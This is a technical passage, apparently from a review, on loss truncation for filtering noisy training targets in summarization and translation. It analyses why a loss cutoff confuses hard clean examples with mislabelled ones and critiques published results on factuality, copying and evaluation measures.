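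They made images hard in a different way in each of three datasets. The first had fewer images of the hard classes, down to a sixteenth of the number in the easiest ones. The second had more varied images in the hard classes. For the third, they altered images to look more like another class. Both difficulty and label noise raised the loss in every dataset. The table shows the results of dropping the half of the images with the highest loss. About 20 percent of the labels were wrong, and "hard" refers to correctly labelled images at the highest level of difficulty.

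| Source of difficulty | Wrong labels removed | Hard images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Few images in the class | 69% | 3% |
| Varied images in the class | 73% | 38% |
| Images close to another class | 82% | 46% |

Dropping half of the images at random would have kept 50 percent of the hard ones. Filtering by loss kept fewer in all three datasets and removed almost every hard image from the small classes. Dropping a smaller fraction did not solve the problem for those classes. When Forouzesh and Thiran instead fitted a mixture of curves to the losses, the filter dropped only 6 percent of the images, but these included 43 percent of the hard images and only 10 percent of the mislabeled ones.

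These are images with random wrong labels, so the exact shares will not carry over to text, but the same bias exists in summarization. Goyal and colleagues took 1,000 training examples and compared the quarter whose summaries shared the most word pairs with their articles to the quarter that shared the fewest. On CNN/DailyMail and a set of interview summaries, BART gave the high-overlap summaries much higher probability throughout training. On XSum, where almost every summary is reworded, the two groups had similar probabilities. Truncation on CNN/DailyMail would therefore tend to drop reworded summaries first, including accurate ones like the "famine-hit" headline. Generated summaries that copied less also contained more factual errors, so truncation may reduce errors partly by teaching the model to copy.

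Accurate words within a single target can also have high loss. In the summary about Jack Lam, the token-level cutoff removed "Bristol" at one checkpoint and "club" at another, although the article supports both.

Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, treat difficulty as a sign of a wrong label and propose two losses based on that assumption. Piecewise-zero Loss is log loss with a fixed cutoff, and it ignores any image whose label has a probability below a chosen value. A cutoff of 0.02, for example, drops images with a loss above 3.9. This loss worked best after one epoch of ordinary training. Blurry Loss multiplies the log loss by p^γ, where p is the label's probability, which shrinks the loss on improbable labels. When p is below e^(−1/γ), which is about 0.14 for γ = 0.5, training lowers it further.

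They trained classifiers with each loss and then measured how well a standard method detected incorrect labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Focal loss gives hard images extra weight, which is the opposite of what the new losses do.

| Wrong labels | Log loss | Focal loss | Piecewise-zero Loss |
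|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.503 | 0.520 | 0.510 |
| 40% | 0.712 | 0.718 | 0.801 |

With 40 percent wrong labels, ignoring the improbable ones, as Piecewise-zero Loss does, helped a lot. With 10 percent, it helped very little, and focal loss, which gives hard images extra weight, worked slightly better, as one would expect if most high-loss images in the cleaner data are merely hard. Pellegrino and colleagues say focal loss did better because it flags fewer images, which favours precision. On test images whose existing errors human reviewers had removed, Piecewise-zero Loss was slightly ahead at 10 percent, by 0.590 to 0.587. The comparison favours Piecewise-zero Loss, their own method, because they tuned its cutoff for each setting but used a fixed setting for focal loss.

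The best cutoff also varied with the share of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best probability cutoff rose from 0.04 with 10 percent wrong labels to 0.10 with 40 percent, so the best loss cutoff fell from 3.2 to 2.3.

If the clean examples with the highest losses share a property, such as a rare subject, little copied text or an unusual style, that is a sign that they are hard for the model. A developer can compare these properties in the examples above and below the planned cutoff. If the examples above it contain far more reworded targets but only slightly more noise, the cutoff mostly separates examples by style. Repeating the test with a stronger model also helps, because the loss on a clean example should fall as the model improves, while a wrong random label stays improbable. The stronger model is less reliable for detecting invented facts, because it may know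 them.

### When the gap opens and closes

Loss can separate noisy from clean examples only during part of training. Before fine-tuning, the model has not learned the task, so both groups have high loss. It then learns patterns that many clean examples share, and the loss on clean examples falls faster. If training continues long enough, the model also memorises the wrong targets, and the loss on noisy examples falls too.

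Zhao and colleagues tracked the first two stages after replacing 5 percent of code summaries with random tokens. The table shows the average loss of the random summaries minus that of the real ones, for two small models pretrained on code.

| Model | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.44 | 1.95 |
| CodeT5+ | −0.40 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the first epoch, CodeT5+ had higher loss on the real summaries than on random tokens, so truncating then would have dropped good data first. The gap did not close within ten epochs, probably because random text is very hard to memorise.

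The gap between the losses on wrong and correct labels did begin to close in the other task, classifying the purpose of code changes with only 700 training examples. With 5 or 10 percent wrong labels, CodeLlama's loss on them rose until about the fifth epoch and then fell. With 15 percent, it fell without rising first, along with the loss on the correct labels. Qwen2.5-Coder's loss on the wrong labels fell from the first epoch at every noise level, though it stayed higher than the loss on the correct ones.

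Memorisation can eventually remove the loss gap between noisy and clean examples. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answers to nearly all of the mislabelled problems (5485 in this example), although they had seen only the wrong ones in training. By the end of training, they gave the wrong answers from the data instead, while still solving new problems correctly. A loss cutoff would have worked very well at step 4,000, when the models gave the wrong answers low probability, but hardly at all at the end.

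How long the useful period lasts depends on the model and the noise. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found a long phase in BERT's fine-tuning when the model had learned the task but not yet memorised the wrong labels. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two similar models, behaved the same way. The paper concludes that exactly when training stops matters less for such models.

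Merdjanovska and colleagues compared real and artificial label errors over 100 epochs of training. With artificial errors, the model at first agreed more with the correct labels than with the wrong ones in its training data. With real errors, it fitted the wrong labels from the start. The long phase in BERT may therefore be more typical of random noise than of the mistakes in real datasets.

Noisy examples can even reach a low loss before clean ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers memorised the wrong answers faster than the correct ones, especially when wrong answers were rare. These models memorised the training data long before they could solve new problems, so while memorising they had not yet found a rule that would make the correct answers easier to learn. In text classification, *Hide and Seek in Noise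 Labels* (2025) found that the losses of correct and wrong labels still coincided during training, so a gap may never open.

For summarization, Goyal and colleagues saved ten checkpoints while fine-tuning BART and PEGASUS, another summarization model, and generated summaries of 800 articles with each. On XSum, factual errors gradually became more frequent during training, although the researchers had expected the opposite. BART learned how much to reword the articles in about the first 10 percent of training, and later training taught it more of the unsupported details in the data. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference summaries, still rose from 41.9 to 44.7 over the same period. A developer who watched only that score would have continued training well after the model began to pick up invented facts.

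A cutoff on XSum should therefore work best soon after the model has learned the style of the summaries, although Goyal and colleagues did not compare starting points for truncation. A developer can look for this period in other data by computing the AUC at several checkpoints. The developer can also keep a second labelled sample in the training data. If its AUC falls while the AUC on the held-out sample stays the same, the model is memorising the noise.

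### Dropped examples stay above the cutoff

Truncation can also preserve its own mistakes. The model doesn't train on a dropped example, so that example's loss falls only if training on other examples helps. Suppose the cutoff is 3.0 after the hot start and a clean summary on a rare subject has a loss of 3.5. Over the next epoch, the model improves on the kept examples and the cutoff falls to 2.4, but the rare summary's loss falls only to 3.3. The gap between its loss and the cutoff has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, so it is even less likely to return. A noisy example that started just below the cutoff is more likely to stay in the training set, because the model trains on it and its loss falls.

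Xia and colleagues point out that an example can have a high loss either because its label is wrong or because it belongs to a rare group and the filter has not selected it yet. They illustrate this with images of handwritten digits in which some digits are rare. The network learned the common digits first and gave the rare ones high loss, so a filter that kept only low-loss images never selected them. They also warn that early errors accumulate, because each wrong selection affects the model that makes the next selection.

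The same process can make a filter look better than it is. Pellegrino and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with 40 percent wrong labels, and their two losses separated the probabilities of correct and wrong labels much more than ordinary log loss did. They knew which labels were wrong, so they could tell that the improvement was real. But ignoring any group of examples tends to keep its loss high, whether or not the group is noisy. A clear gap in the histogram after truncation starts is therefore weak evidence that the cutoff is in the right place, and the developer should measure the AUC before truncation starts.

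To detect this problem, a script can count how often it drops each labelled example. If it drops the same clean examples in every epoch, and they share a subject or style, truncation is probably keeping that group out of training. A short test can confirm this by training a copy of the model for a few steps on some of the dropped examples. If the group is hard but clean, the loss on similar held-out examples should fall. Random errors have no shared pattern, so training on some of them should not help with others. Predictable noise does have a shared pattern, so it would also pass this test.

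### Groups with different typical losses

The last cause arises even with a perfectly trained model. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) prove when a smaller loss implies a correct label in classification. They assume that each input has one true class and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that class. T(i→j) is the share of class i inputs that are labeled j in the data. The proof has three steps.

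1. The model with the lowest possible average log loss on the noisy data gives each label its true frequency, so for an input of class i it gives label j the probability T(i→j).
2. The loss on a correct example with label j is therefore −ln T(j→j), and the loss on an input of class i wrongly labelled j is −ln T(i→j).
3. If T(j→j) is larger than T(i→j) for every other class i, each correct example with label j has a smaller loss than each wrong example with label j.

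The theorem's condition also requires T(j→j) to be larger than T(j→i), so the correct label must be the most common one for each class. Under the two requirements together, the correct share must be larger than any single type of error into or out of the class.

The proof compares only examples with the same label. Here is a made-up set of news articles that meets the condition. Editors label 40 percent of the business articles correctly and split the rest equally between "politics" and "world". They label 55 percent of the politics articles correctly and the other 45 percent as "world", and they make no mistakes on world news. The perfect model's losses are as follows.

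| True class | Labelled business | Labelled politics | Labelled world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | **0.92** | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Politics | never | **0.60** | 0.80 |
| World | never | never | **0** |

In each column, the correct examples (in bold) have the smallest loss, as the theorem implies. But a single cutoff of 0.85 would drop every correctly labelled business article and keep the politics articles wrongly labelled "world".

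Gui and colleagues confirmed both points on CIFAR-10. When they changed at least half of the labels in a class to one other class, which breaks the condition, mislabeled examples could have lower loss than correctly labeled ones. When they switched up to 40 percent of the labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, typical losses differed too much between classes to be comparable. At the 40 percent setting, 92.0 percent of the images they kept had correct labels when they chose the lowest-loss images overall, and 95.0 percent did when they ranked images within each label. When they replaced half of the labels at random, which made all classes equally noisy, ranking within labels made almost no difference (94.6 against 94.7 percent).

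A real model is never perfect, so a second theorem allows for errors in its probabilities. The ordering still holds if every probability is within half the difference between T(j→j) and T(i→j) of its ideal value. For the label "politics" in the example, that limit is (0.55 − 0.30)/2, or about 0.125. Gui and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of their data. The gap in loss widened as the data grew, presumably because the model came closer to the ideal one.

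Neither theorem covers errors that depend on the individual input, and the researchers leave those errors to future work. This is a serious limitation for summarization, where a date is unsupported because the article being summarized omits it.

The condition also fails in text generation because an article has many valid summaries. Suppose 80 percent of the targets for a type of article are valid and divided equally among ten wordings, while the other 20 percent use one stock sentence with a false claim. A perfect model gives each valid wording a probability of 0.08, for a loss of 2.5, and the false sentence a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6. Every noisy target then has a lower loss than every clean one.

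In summarization, the nearest equivalent of a label is a group of examples with similar typical losses, such as those from one source or of one length. Suppose a dataset combines short, formulaic sports reports with longer features. The mean loss is 1.0 for clean reports, 1.8 for noisy reports, 2.0 for clean features and 2.8 for noisy features, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. Within either source, the AUC is 0.92. If the sources are the same size and equally noisy, the AUC for the combined data is 0.80, because a noisy sports report usually has a lower loss than a clean feature. If only the sports reports contain noise, the combined AUC falls to 0.64, and a cutoff would drop mostly clean features.

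A developer can detect this by computing the AUC separately for each source, subject or length range. If the AUCs within groups are clearly higher than the AUC for the whole sample, the loss does help identify noisy examples, but differences between groups obscure the difference between noisy and clean examples.

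## Judging the model trained with truncation

A model trained with truncation can score better than an ordinary one for reasons other than cleaner data. It may have trained with a lower learning rate, or it may write shorter summaries or copy more from the article. A fair test compares models that differ only in which examples they trained on, and it measures length and copying as well as accuracy.

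### What to train and what to measure

1. Train an ordinary model with the same starting weights, number of steps and learning-rate schedule as the truncated one.
2. Train a random-drop model that has the same hot start and then drops the same share of examples at random.
3. Repeat all three runs with at least three seeds.
4. Generate text from every model for the same held-out inputs, using the same method of choosing words.
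5. Measure factuality, ROUGE, output length and the share of words copied from the input.
6. Ask people to judge a sample of the outputs without telling them which model wrote which.

Comparing the truncated model with the random-drop model shows whether ranking by loss helps. If the random-drop model scores as well, the ranking added nothing. If truncation beats random dropping but not ordinary training, the ranking works, but losing the data hurt more than removing the noise helped. Li and colleagues ran this control for translation from English into four languages. When they dropped 60 percent of the sentences, dropping by loss scored about 1.6 BLEU points higher than dropping at random, judging from their figures. Both models did worse than one trained on all the data.

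A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Averaging three runs of each model reduces it to 0.8. Testing on more outputs also reduces uncertainty. A hallucination rate of 35 percent has a standard error of about 3 points on 300 outputs and 0.9 points on 3,000.

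Truncation can also improve the average score while making the model worse on hard examples like those it dropped. The developer should therefore report scores separately for the sources, subjects or lengths that lost the most training examples.

### Why ROUGE is not enough

ROUGE-1 compares the words of a generated summary with those of a human-written reference. It combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary with the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of words, and ROUGE-L for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

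All of these scores are computed without the article, so a model scores higher when it reproduces errors in the references. The XSum reference that places a fire in Belfast, a city its article never names, has 17 words and ends "in a suspected arson attack in Belfast city centre". A summary that changes only "Belfast" to "Glasgow" matches 16 of the 17 words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.94. A summary that stops after "attack", and so names no city, gets 0.87.

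A factuality measure compares the output with the article instead. The hallucination rate does this by checking names, dates and numbers, while other measures use trained classifiers. FactCC was trained on summaries with artificial errors. DAE was trained on errors marked by people and checks each grammatical link between words in the summary. The absolute scores mean little, so comparing two models on the same measure is more informative. For example, in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that FactCC rated 22.8 percent of an ordinary BART model's XSum summaries as factual, while DAE rated 34.6 percent as factual.

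Factuality measures are also biased, because a model can avoid errors by copying. A model that returns the article's first sentence unchanged has a hallucination rate of zero. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) found that models that copied more from Gigaword articles scored higher on three automatic factuality measures. The paper measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from passages of the article.

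### Headlines judged by people

Kang and Hashimoto mainly judged their headline models by HUSE, a score that estimates how hard it is to tell a model's headlines from human ones. Nine crowd workers rated how typical each headline was, and a classifier then used these ratings and the model's probabilities to guess whether a human or the model wrote it. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it ranges from 0, when the classifier is always right, to 1, when it is guessing at random.

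They also split HUSE into a quality score, which uses only the human ratings, and a diversity score, which equals 1 + HUSE − quality. The diversity score is low when the classifier can recognise the model's headlines from their probabilities even though people rate them highly.

| Model | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Truncated, direct sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
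| Ordinary, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Truncated, rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

With direct sampling, truncation raised quality by 0.12 and lowered diversity by 0.10. The overall score rose by 0.03, which means the classifier was right 71 percent of the time instead of 72.5 percent. Kang and Hashimoto sampled 312 articles for this test. If the classifier saw 312 generated and 312 human headlines, each HUSE score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the overall gain could easily be due to chance. The gain in quality is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real.

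The factuality result is harder to attribute to truncation. Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The truncated model scored 3.79 and human headlines scored 3.63, while the ordinary model scored 3.51 with beam search and 2.96 with direct sampling. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and returns one of the most probable results.

The truncated model's headlines in this test came from rejection sampling, which drew many headlines for each article, kept the tenth with the highest probability under the model, and picked one of those at random. Kang and Hashimoto did not apply rejection sampling to the ordinary model or rate the truncated model's factuality without it. Choosing more probable headlines helps even without truncation, since beam search raised the ordinary model's rating from 2.96 to 3.51, two thirds of the way to the truncated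 model's 3.79. The remaining 0.28 may come from truncation, from the difference between beam search and rejection sampling, or from both.

The ROUGE-L scores don't show clearly whether the truncated model is better. It scored 23.2 with direct sampling, against 22.8 for an ordinary model restricted to its 100 most probable words at each step. But in another comparison, the ordinary model scored 27.9 with direct sampling, which is odd because restricting the choice of words normally raises ROUGE. The two comparisons probably used different test conditions. In the second, the ordinary model scored 41.4 with beam search, and the truncated model's best score was 40.9.

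### A control for copying

Ladhak and colleagues built a control in four steps to test whether truncation makes summaries more faithful to the article than extra copying alone would.

1. Compute the coverage of every training target.
2. Sort the examples by coverage and split them into four groups of about equal size.
3. Fine-tune a separate model on each group, without any method for reducing errors.
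4. Measure the coverage and faithfulness of each model's outputs, and join the four points into a curve.

A method that improves faithfulness by more than copying explains should lie above this curve of faithfulness against coverage. To measure faithfulness, three crowd workers judged whether the article supported each summary, for 200 articles per model. On Gigaword, the model trained on the least extractive quarter of the data had 50 percent coverage and 72 percent faithfulness. The model trained on the most extractive quarter had 87 percent coverage and 89 percent faithfulness.

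The table adds results for Wikihow, which pairs paragraphs of how-to articles with one-sentence summaries. The last column is a straight-line estimate between the two nearest points on the control curve. The coverage and faithfulness columns for the four Wikihow control models appear to be swapped in the paper, so the estimates correct for this.

| Dataset and model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage |
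|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, ordinary | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Gigaword, truncated | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Wikihow, ordinary | 82.8 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| Wikihow, truncated | 84.9 | 87.8 | 88.7 |

Truncation increased both faithfulness and copying on both datasets, but the truncated models still fell slightly below the control curve. In one Wikihow example, the article includes the phrase "any people who take part in your study". The ordinary model wrote "Describe who is involved in the study", while the truncated model stayed closer to the article's wording with "Describe people who take part in your study".

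Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains of recent methods, including truncation, come mainly from more copying. But on Gigaword, truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points, while the extra copying raises the control curve by only about 0.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from something else, perhaps from removing noise. On Wikihow, the extra copying could account for about half of the 0.9-point gain.

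But the truncated model was no better than a control model trained on data chosen with a much simpler filter. The filter only required comparing words to rank Gigaword by coverage, and the control model was trained on the third quarter. It scored 86.7 percent for faithfulness with a coverage of 73.6, so it was about as faithful as the truncated model and copied less. Each faithfulness score is based on 200 articles and probably has a standard error of about two points, so the small distances from the curve are not reliable.

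This control requires four extra training runs and a dataset whose targets vary in how much they copy. It is also impractical for small datasets like Cochrane, where a quarter of the training set is fewer than 900 summaries and a control model would be weaker because it had less data.

### Conflicting results on XSum

Two tests of example-level truncation on XSum with BART-large had different results. Goyal and colleagues saw no improvement in factuality from dropping half of the examples. Cao and colleagues tried three drop fractions and saw small improvements with each.

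| Drop fraction | Factual by FactCC | Factual by DAE | False entities | New words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 22.8% | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
| 0.3 | 23.9% | 36.4% | 16.1% | 26.8% | 44.1 |
| 0.5 | 24.5% | 37.5% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 43.7 |
| 0.7 | 25.5% | 38.8% | 15.9% | 26.6% | 42.7 |

"False entities" is the share of names, dates and numbers in the summaries that a classifier judges both absent from the article and untrue. "New words" is the share of summary words that do not appear in the article.

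The choice of factuality measure does not explain the disagreement, because Goyal and colleagues also used classifiers from the work that introduced DAE. Sample size may explain part of it. Goyal and colleagues measured factuality on 800 articles, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.4 points. At the same drop fraction of 0.5, Cao and colleagues found a 2.9-point gain in factuality, as measured by DAE, on 3,000 articles. A gain of that size could easily go unnoticed in the smaller sample.

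The baselines also differed. Goyal and colleagues trained their ordinary model for the same 10,000 steps as the truncated one, which is less than one pass over XSum at their listed batch size of 16. Cao and colleagues trained only the truncated models themselves and used an ordinary BART model that others had already fine-tuned on XSum. Goyal and colleagues found that factual errors on XSum increase with longer training, so a baseline trained for longer would make truncation look better.

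Comparing only the truncated models avoids the baseline problem. As the drop fraction increased from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of summaries rated factual rose by 2.4 percentage points under DAE and 1.6 under FactCC, while the share of new words fell by only 0.2 points. Cao and colleagues suggest that the gains from truncation may come from more copying, but copying barely changed over this range. Dropping more high-loss examples therefore seems to have reduced errors slightly for reasons other than copying, although with a single run at each setting, the difference could be due to chance.

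ROUGE-1 fell with each increase in the drop fraction, from 45.1 to 42.7, so by ROUGE alone the best fraction would have been zero. Some of the fall may be a real loss of quality from training on fewer examples, and some is to be expected when a model stops reproducing unsupported details in the references. ROUGE scores don't show how much each contributed. Cao and colleagues ran a human evaluation, but not of example-level truncation.

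Flores and Cohan also found a small improvement on XSum, where the hallucination rate fell from 76.9 to 72.6 percent with truncation. Their model had already been trained on XSum before either run, so truncation could only stop it from learning more unsupported details or help it forget some. The three studies suggest that example-level truncation reduces errors on XSum by a few percentage points at best and leaves most of them.

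### Hallucination rates on five datasets

Flores and Cohan trained one BART model normally and another with loss truncation, each for one epoch, on each of their five datasets. The last column gives the ratio of average loss on noisy examples to average loss on clean ones after one epoch, taken from the loss comparison described earlier.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Truncated | Relative fall | Loss ratio |
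|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 38% | 1.5 |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 87% | 2.5 |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 16% | 1.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 14% | 1.2 |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 6% | 1.1 |

The relative falls roughly follow the loss ratios. MedEasi has the largest fall and the largest ratio, XSum has the smallest of both, and only Cochrane and ASSET are out of order. This pattern would be expected if truncation works better where noisy examples stand out more. But it comes from five datasets and a single run of each model, and it depends mostly on MedEasi and Cochrane, where other explanations are plausible.

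Truncation probably filtered little noise on MedEasi, because a cutoff probably applied only to the last 397 training examples. With c = 0.2, it would have dropped about 79 of them, which seems too few to cut the hallucination rate from 35.7 to 4.6 percent. Even with c = 0.8, it would have dropped only about 318, all at the end of the run, which is closer to stopping training early than to cleaning the dataset.

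The other MedEasi scores suggest that the truncated model copied more. Its SARI fell from 40.5 to 32.6. SARI scores a simplified sentence on the words it adds, deletes and keeps, so a model that returns the input unchanged does poorly. Its score on QuestEval, which uses automatically generated questions to compare a text with its source, rose from 0.588 to 0.656. A model that mostly repeats its input would show this pattern and have a very low hallucination rate. Chance differences between runs could also have produced these changes, since the batch size was one and the run had fewer than 1,400 steps. Counting the outputs that are identical to their inputs would test for copying, and training with more seeds would test for chance.

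On Cochrane, a cutoff was active for about 72 percent of the epoch, so truncation could have had a substantial effect. For the review with 34 women, the model trained with truncation was one of the few that did not invent a date for the evidence. But its ROUGE-L fell from 44.7 to 37.6, which could mean that its summaries became shorter.

Length matters because the hallucination rate counts a summary as wrong if it contains even one unsupported item. Suppose each sentence has an 11 percent chance of containing one. A ten-sentence summary then has a 69 percent chance of counting as wrong, compared with 44 percent for a five-sentence summary. Halving the length would therefore lower the rate by about as much as it fell on Cochrane, without making any sentence more accurate. Flores and Cohan do not report lengths with these scores, but Ji and colleagues found that truncation shortened generated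 stories, so this possibility needs checking. Reporting the number of unsupported items per 100 words would remove most of the effect of length.

The difference of 2.8 points on ASSET is about one standard error, which is too small to interpret. The test set has only 359 sentences, so the rates correspond to about 61 and 51 outputs with unsupported items. ROUGE-L on ASSET also fell, from 86.0 to 77.7. The CNN/DailyMail test set has 11,490 articles, so sampling error can't explain the 9.3-point fall in the rate of outputs with unsupported items. ROUGE-L fell by less than one point there, which makes this the clearest of the five results in favour of truncation, although it too comes from a single run.

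Flores and Cohan also applied truncation to Flan-T5, a stronger model than BART, and reported lower hallucination rates on several datasets, such as 25.7 percent on CNN/DailyMail. They gave no results for Flan-T5 without truncation, so the improvement may come entirely from the stronger model.

### Translation with added noise

Li and colleagues added known noise to one million English–French sentence pairs and trained translation models from scratch. In one test, the added pairs had an untranslated copy of the source sentence as their target. The researchers give the amount of noise as a percentage of the clean data, so "50 percent" means a third of the combined data is noisy. The table shows BLEU scores averaged over three seeds.

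| Noise added | Share of all data | Ordinary | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 34.9 | 33.2 |
| 20% | 17% | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| 30% | 23% | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| 40% | 29% | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| 50% | 33% | 28.6 | 29.4 |

Truncation did worse than ordinary training at the two lowest noise levels and slightly better at the three highest. The largest difference was at 10 percent noise, where truncation scored 1.7 points lower. Untranslated text may be noise that a model can predict. After a few source-language words in the target, the model can copy the rest of the sentence, so the mean loss may be lower than on a real translation. Truncation would then drop good translations and keep the copies.

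That explanation does not account for the gains at higher noise levels, and some of the pattern may be chance. The ordinary model's score rose from 30.6 to 31.0 when the noise increased from 30 to 40 percent, so differences of half a point mean little even with three seeds. Li and colleagues also report the best of three drop fractions for truncation (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), whereas ordinary training has no such setting. If they chose the fraction by the reported scores, the comparison favours truncation. But none of the three fractions could have removed all the noise at the highest level, because dropping 20 percent of the data with a perfect ranking would still leave 17 percent of the rest noisy.

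In a second test, the added pairs had target words in random order. This noise should be easier to detect by loss, because the words are hard to predict. But it lowered the ordinary model's score only from 36.5 to 35.5 at the highest noise level, so truncation had little room to improve on ordinary training. The two scored the same at every level except the highest, where truncation gained 0.2 points.

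Without added noise, truncation made little difference. In a model that translated English into eight languages, the average BLEU score was 29.9 with truncation and 30.1 without. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on CNN/DailyMail, which is closer to the usual use of truncation. Truncation changed ROUGE-1 from 42.19 to 42.22 for T5-small and from 43.50 to 43.22 for BART-base. They did not measure factuality in this experiment, so their results do not conflict with the lower hallucination rate that Flores and Cohan found on the same dataset.

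## What to use when one cutoff does not separate noise

Some alternatives to a single cutoff on example losses rank tokens instead of whole examples, and some replace the loss with another score. Others reduce the influence of a suspect target without dropping it, or check the targets directly. Each addresses only some causes of overlap, so the choice depends on which causes appear in the labelled sample.

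### Truncating tokens

When a summary has three wrong words and 17 correct ones, the correct words dilute the loss from the wrong ones, so a developer can apply the cutoff to individual tokens instead. Goyal and colleagues did this on XSum, in the same experiment where dropping half of the summaries brought no benefit. In the second half of training, they ignored every token whose loss was above the median of the last 10,000 token losses. The rate of factual errors fell, while ROUGE and the amount of copied text stayed close to those of the ordinary model.

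In the summary about the rugby player Jack Lam, the token cutoff removed "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018". The article supports none of these, and the model could still learn from most of the other words. An example-level cutoff has to either keep all three errors or discard the whole sentence.

Token truncation often keeps the end of a wrong word, such as the "er" in "flanker". It also does not teach the model what to write in place of a skipped token, as Cao and colleagues point out.

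Cao and colleagues also tested token truncation on 3,000 XSum articles, using the same measures as for example-level truncation. At a drop fraction of 0.5, they used a checkpoint that Goyal and colleagues supplied.

| Model | Factual by FactCC | Factual by DAE | False entities | New words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
| Examples, 0.5 | 24.5% | 37.5% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 43.7 |
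| Tokens, 0.3 | 25.4% | 34.7% | 16.6% | 28.0% | 43.3 |
| Tokens, 0.5 | 23.5% | 36.6% | 17.8% | 25.3% | 42.2 |
| Tokens, 0.7 | 27.2% | 41.7% | 19.9% | 24.0% | 35.5 |

At a drop fraction of 0.5, token truncation did slightly worse than example-level truncation on all five measures, though differences of about one point in factuality could be chance. At 0.7, the two sentence-level classifiers rated more summaries factual, but the share of false names and numbers rose and ROUGE-1 fell by almost ten points. Names are among the hardest tokens to predict, so dropping 70 percent of tokens probably removes much of the training signal for predicting the right names. One result clearly supports truncating tokens instead of examples, another fails to confirm it, and neither supports a large drop fraction.

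Goyal and colleagues also reversed the rule for data in which models copy too much. On CNN/DailyMail and a set of interviews, after the first 3,000 of 8,000 training steps, they began ignoring the 20 percent of tokens with the lowest loss. Most of these tokens continue a copied phrase, and the resulting summaries copied about as little as the human ones. Less copying tends to bring more factual errors, so this would help only if truncation has made a model copy too much.

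### Scoring only names, dates and numbers

Flores and Cohan found that an invented name or number had a much higher loss than a supported one on three of their datasets, although the losses of whole examples overlapped. They therefore added up the losses of the entity tokens alone and dropped the examples with the highest totals:

score = −(sum of log p over the entity tokens)

loss = NLL if score < cutoff, otherwise 0

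The printed formula is missing the minus sign, so it gives the least probable entities the lowest scores. A program using it would keep the worst examples and drop the best.

The score is a sum, so it also penalises targets for mentioning many entities. With the average losses on Cochrane, a correct summary with ten supported entity tokens scores 3.3, while one with two supported tokens and one invented token scores about 2.3. Dividing by the number of entity tokens would give 0.33 and 0.75, which ranks the two summaries correctly. A target without entities scores zero, so this filter can never drop it.

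| Dataset | Hallucination rate, truncated by loss | Hallucination rate, truncated by entity score | ROUGE-L, by loss | ROUGE-L, by entity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 42.7% | 20.6% | 37.6 | 21.8 |
| MedEasi | 4.6% | 7.0% | 47.3 | 45.1 |
| ASSET | 14.2% | 6.9% | 77.7 | 45.1 (doubtful) |
| CNN/DailyMail | 58.8% | 61.3% | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| XSum | 72.6% | 75.5% | 36.4 | 34.5 |

On Cochrane, the hallucination rate halved, but ROUGE-L also fell to half the ordinary model's 44.7, and QuestEval fell from 0.523 to 0.446. In Flores and Cohan's example, the model no longer invents a date, but one of its sentences runs two statements together and makes no sense. Some of the drop in hallucinations may therefore come from summaries that contain less information.

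The ASSET scores probably contain a copying error. The SARI of 37.9 and ROUGE-L of 45.1 are identical to those for MedEasi, while every other model scored at least 77.7 in ROUGE-L on ASSET. The lower hallucination rate may be genuine, but the accompanying loss in quality is unknown.

Entity scoring did worse than plain truncation on the other three datasets. Flores and Cohan suggest that these datasets are noisier because their creators scraped them from the web. A simpler explanation for XSum is that unsupported entities had lower loss than supported ones in their own measurements. Besides the score, the entity runs also differed in other settings. They recomputed the cutoff every 500 examples instead of every 1,000, and on ASSET, CNN/DailyMail and XSum they used a "40% truncate rate" instead of 80%.

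### Using the model's other guesses

The loss depends only on the probability of the target token, so it can't show whether the model expected something else or had no clear expectation. Li and colleagues proposed the error norm, which also uses the probabilities of all the other tokens:

error norm = √((1 − p)² + sum of q²)

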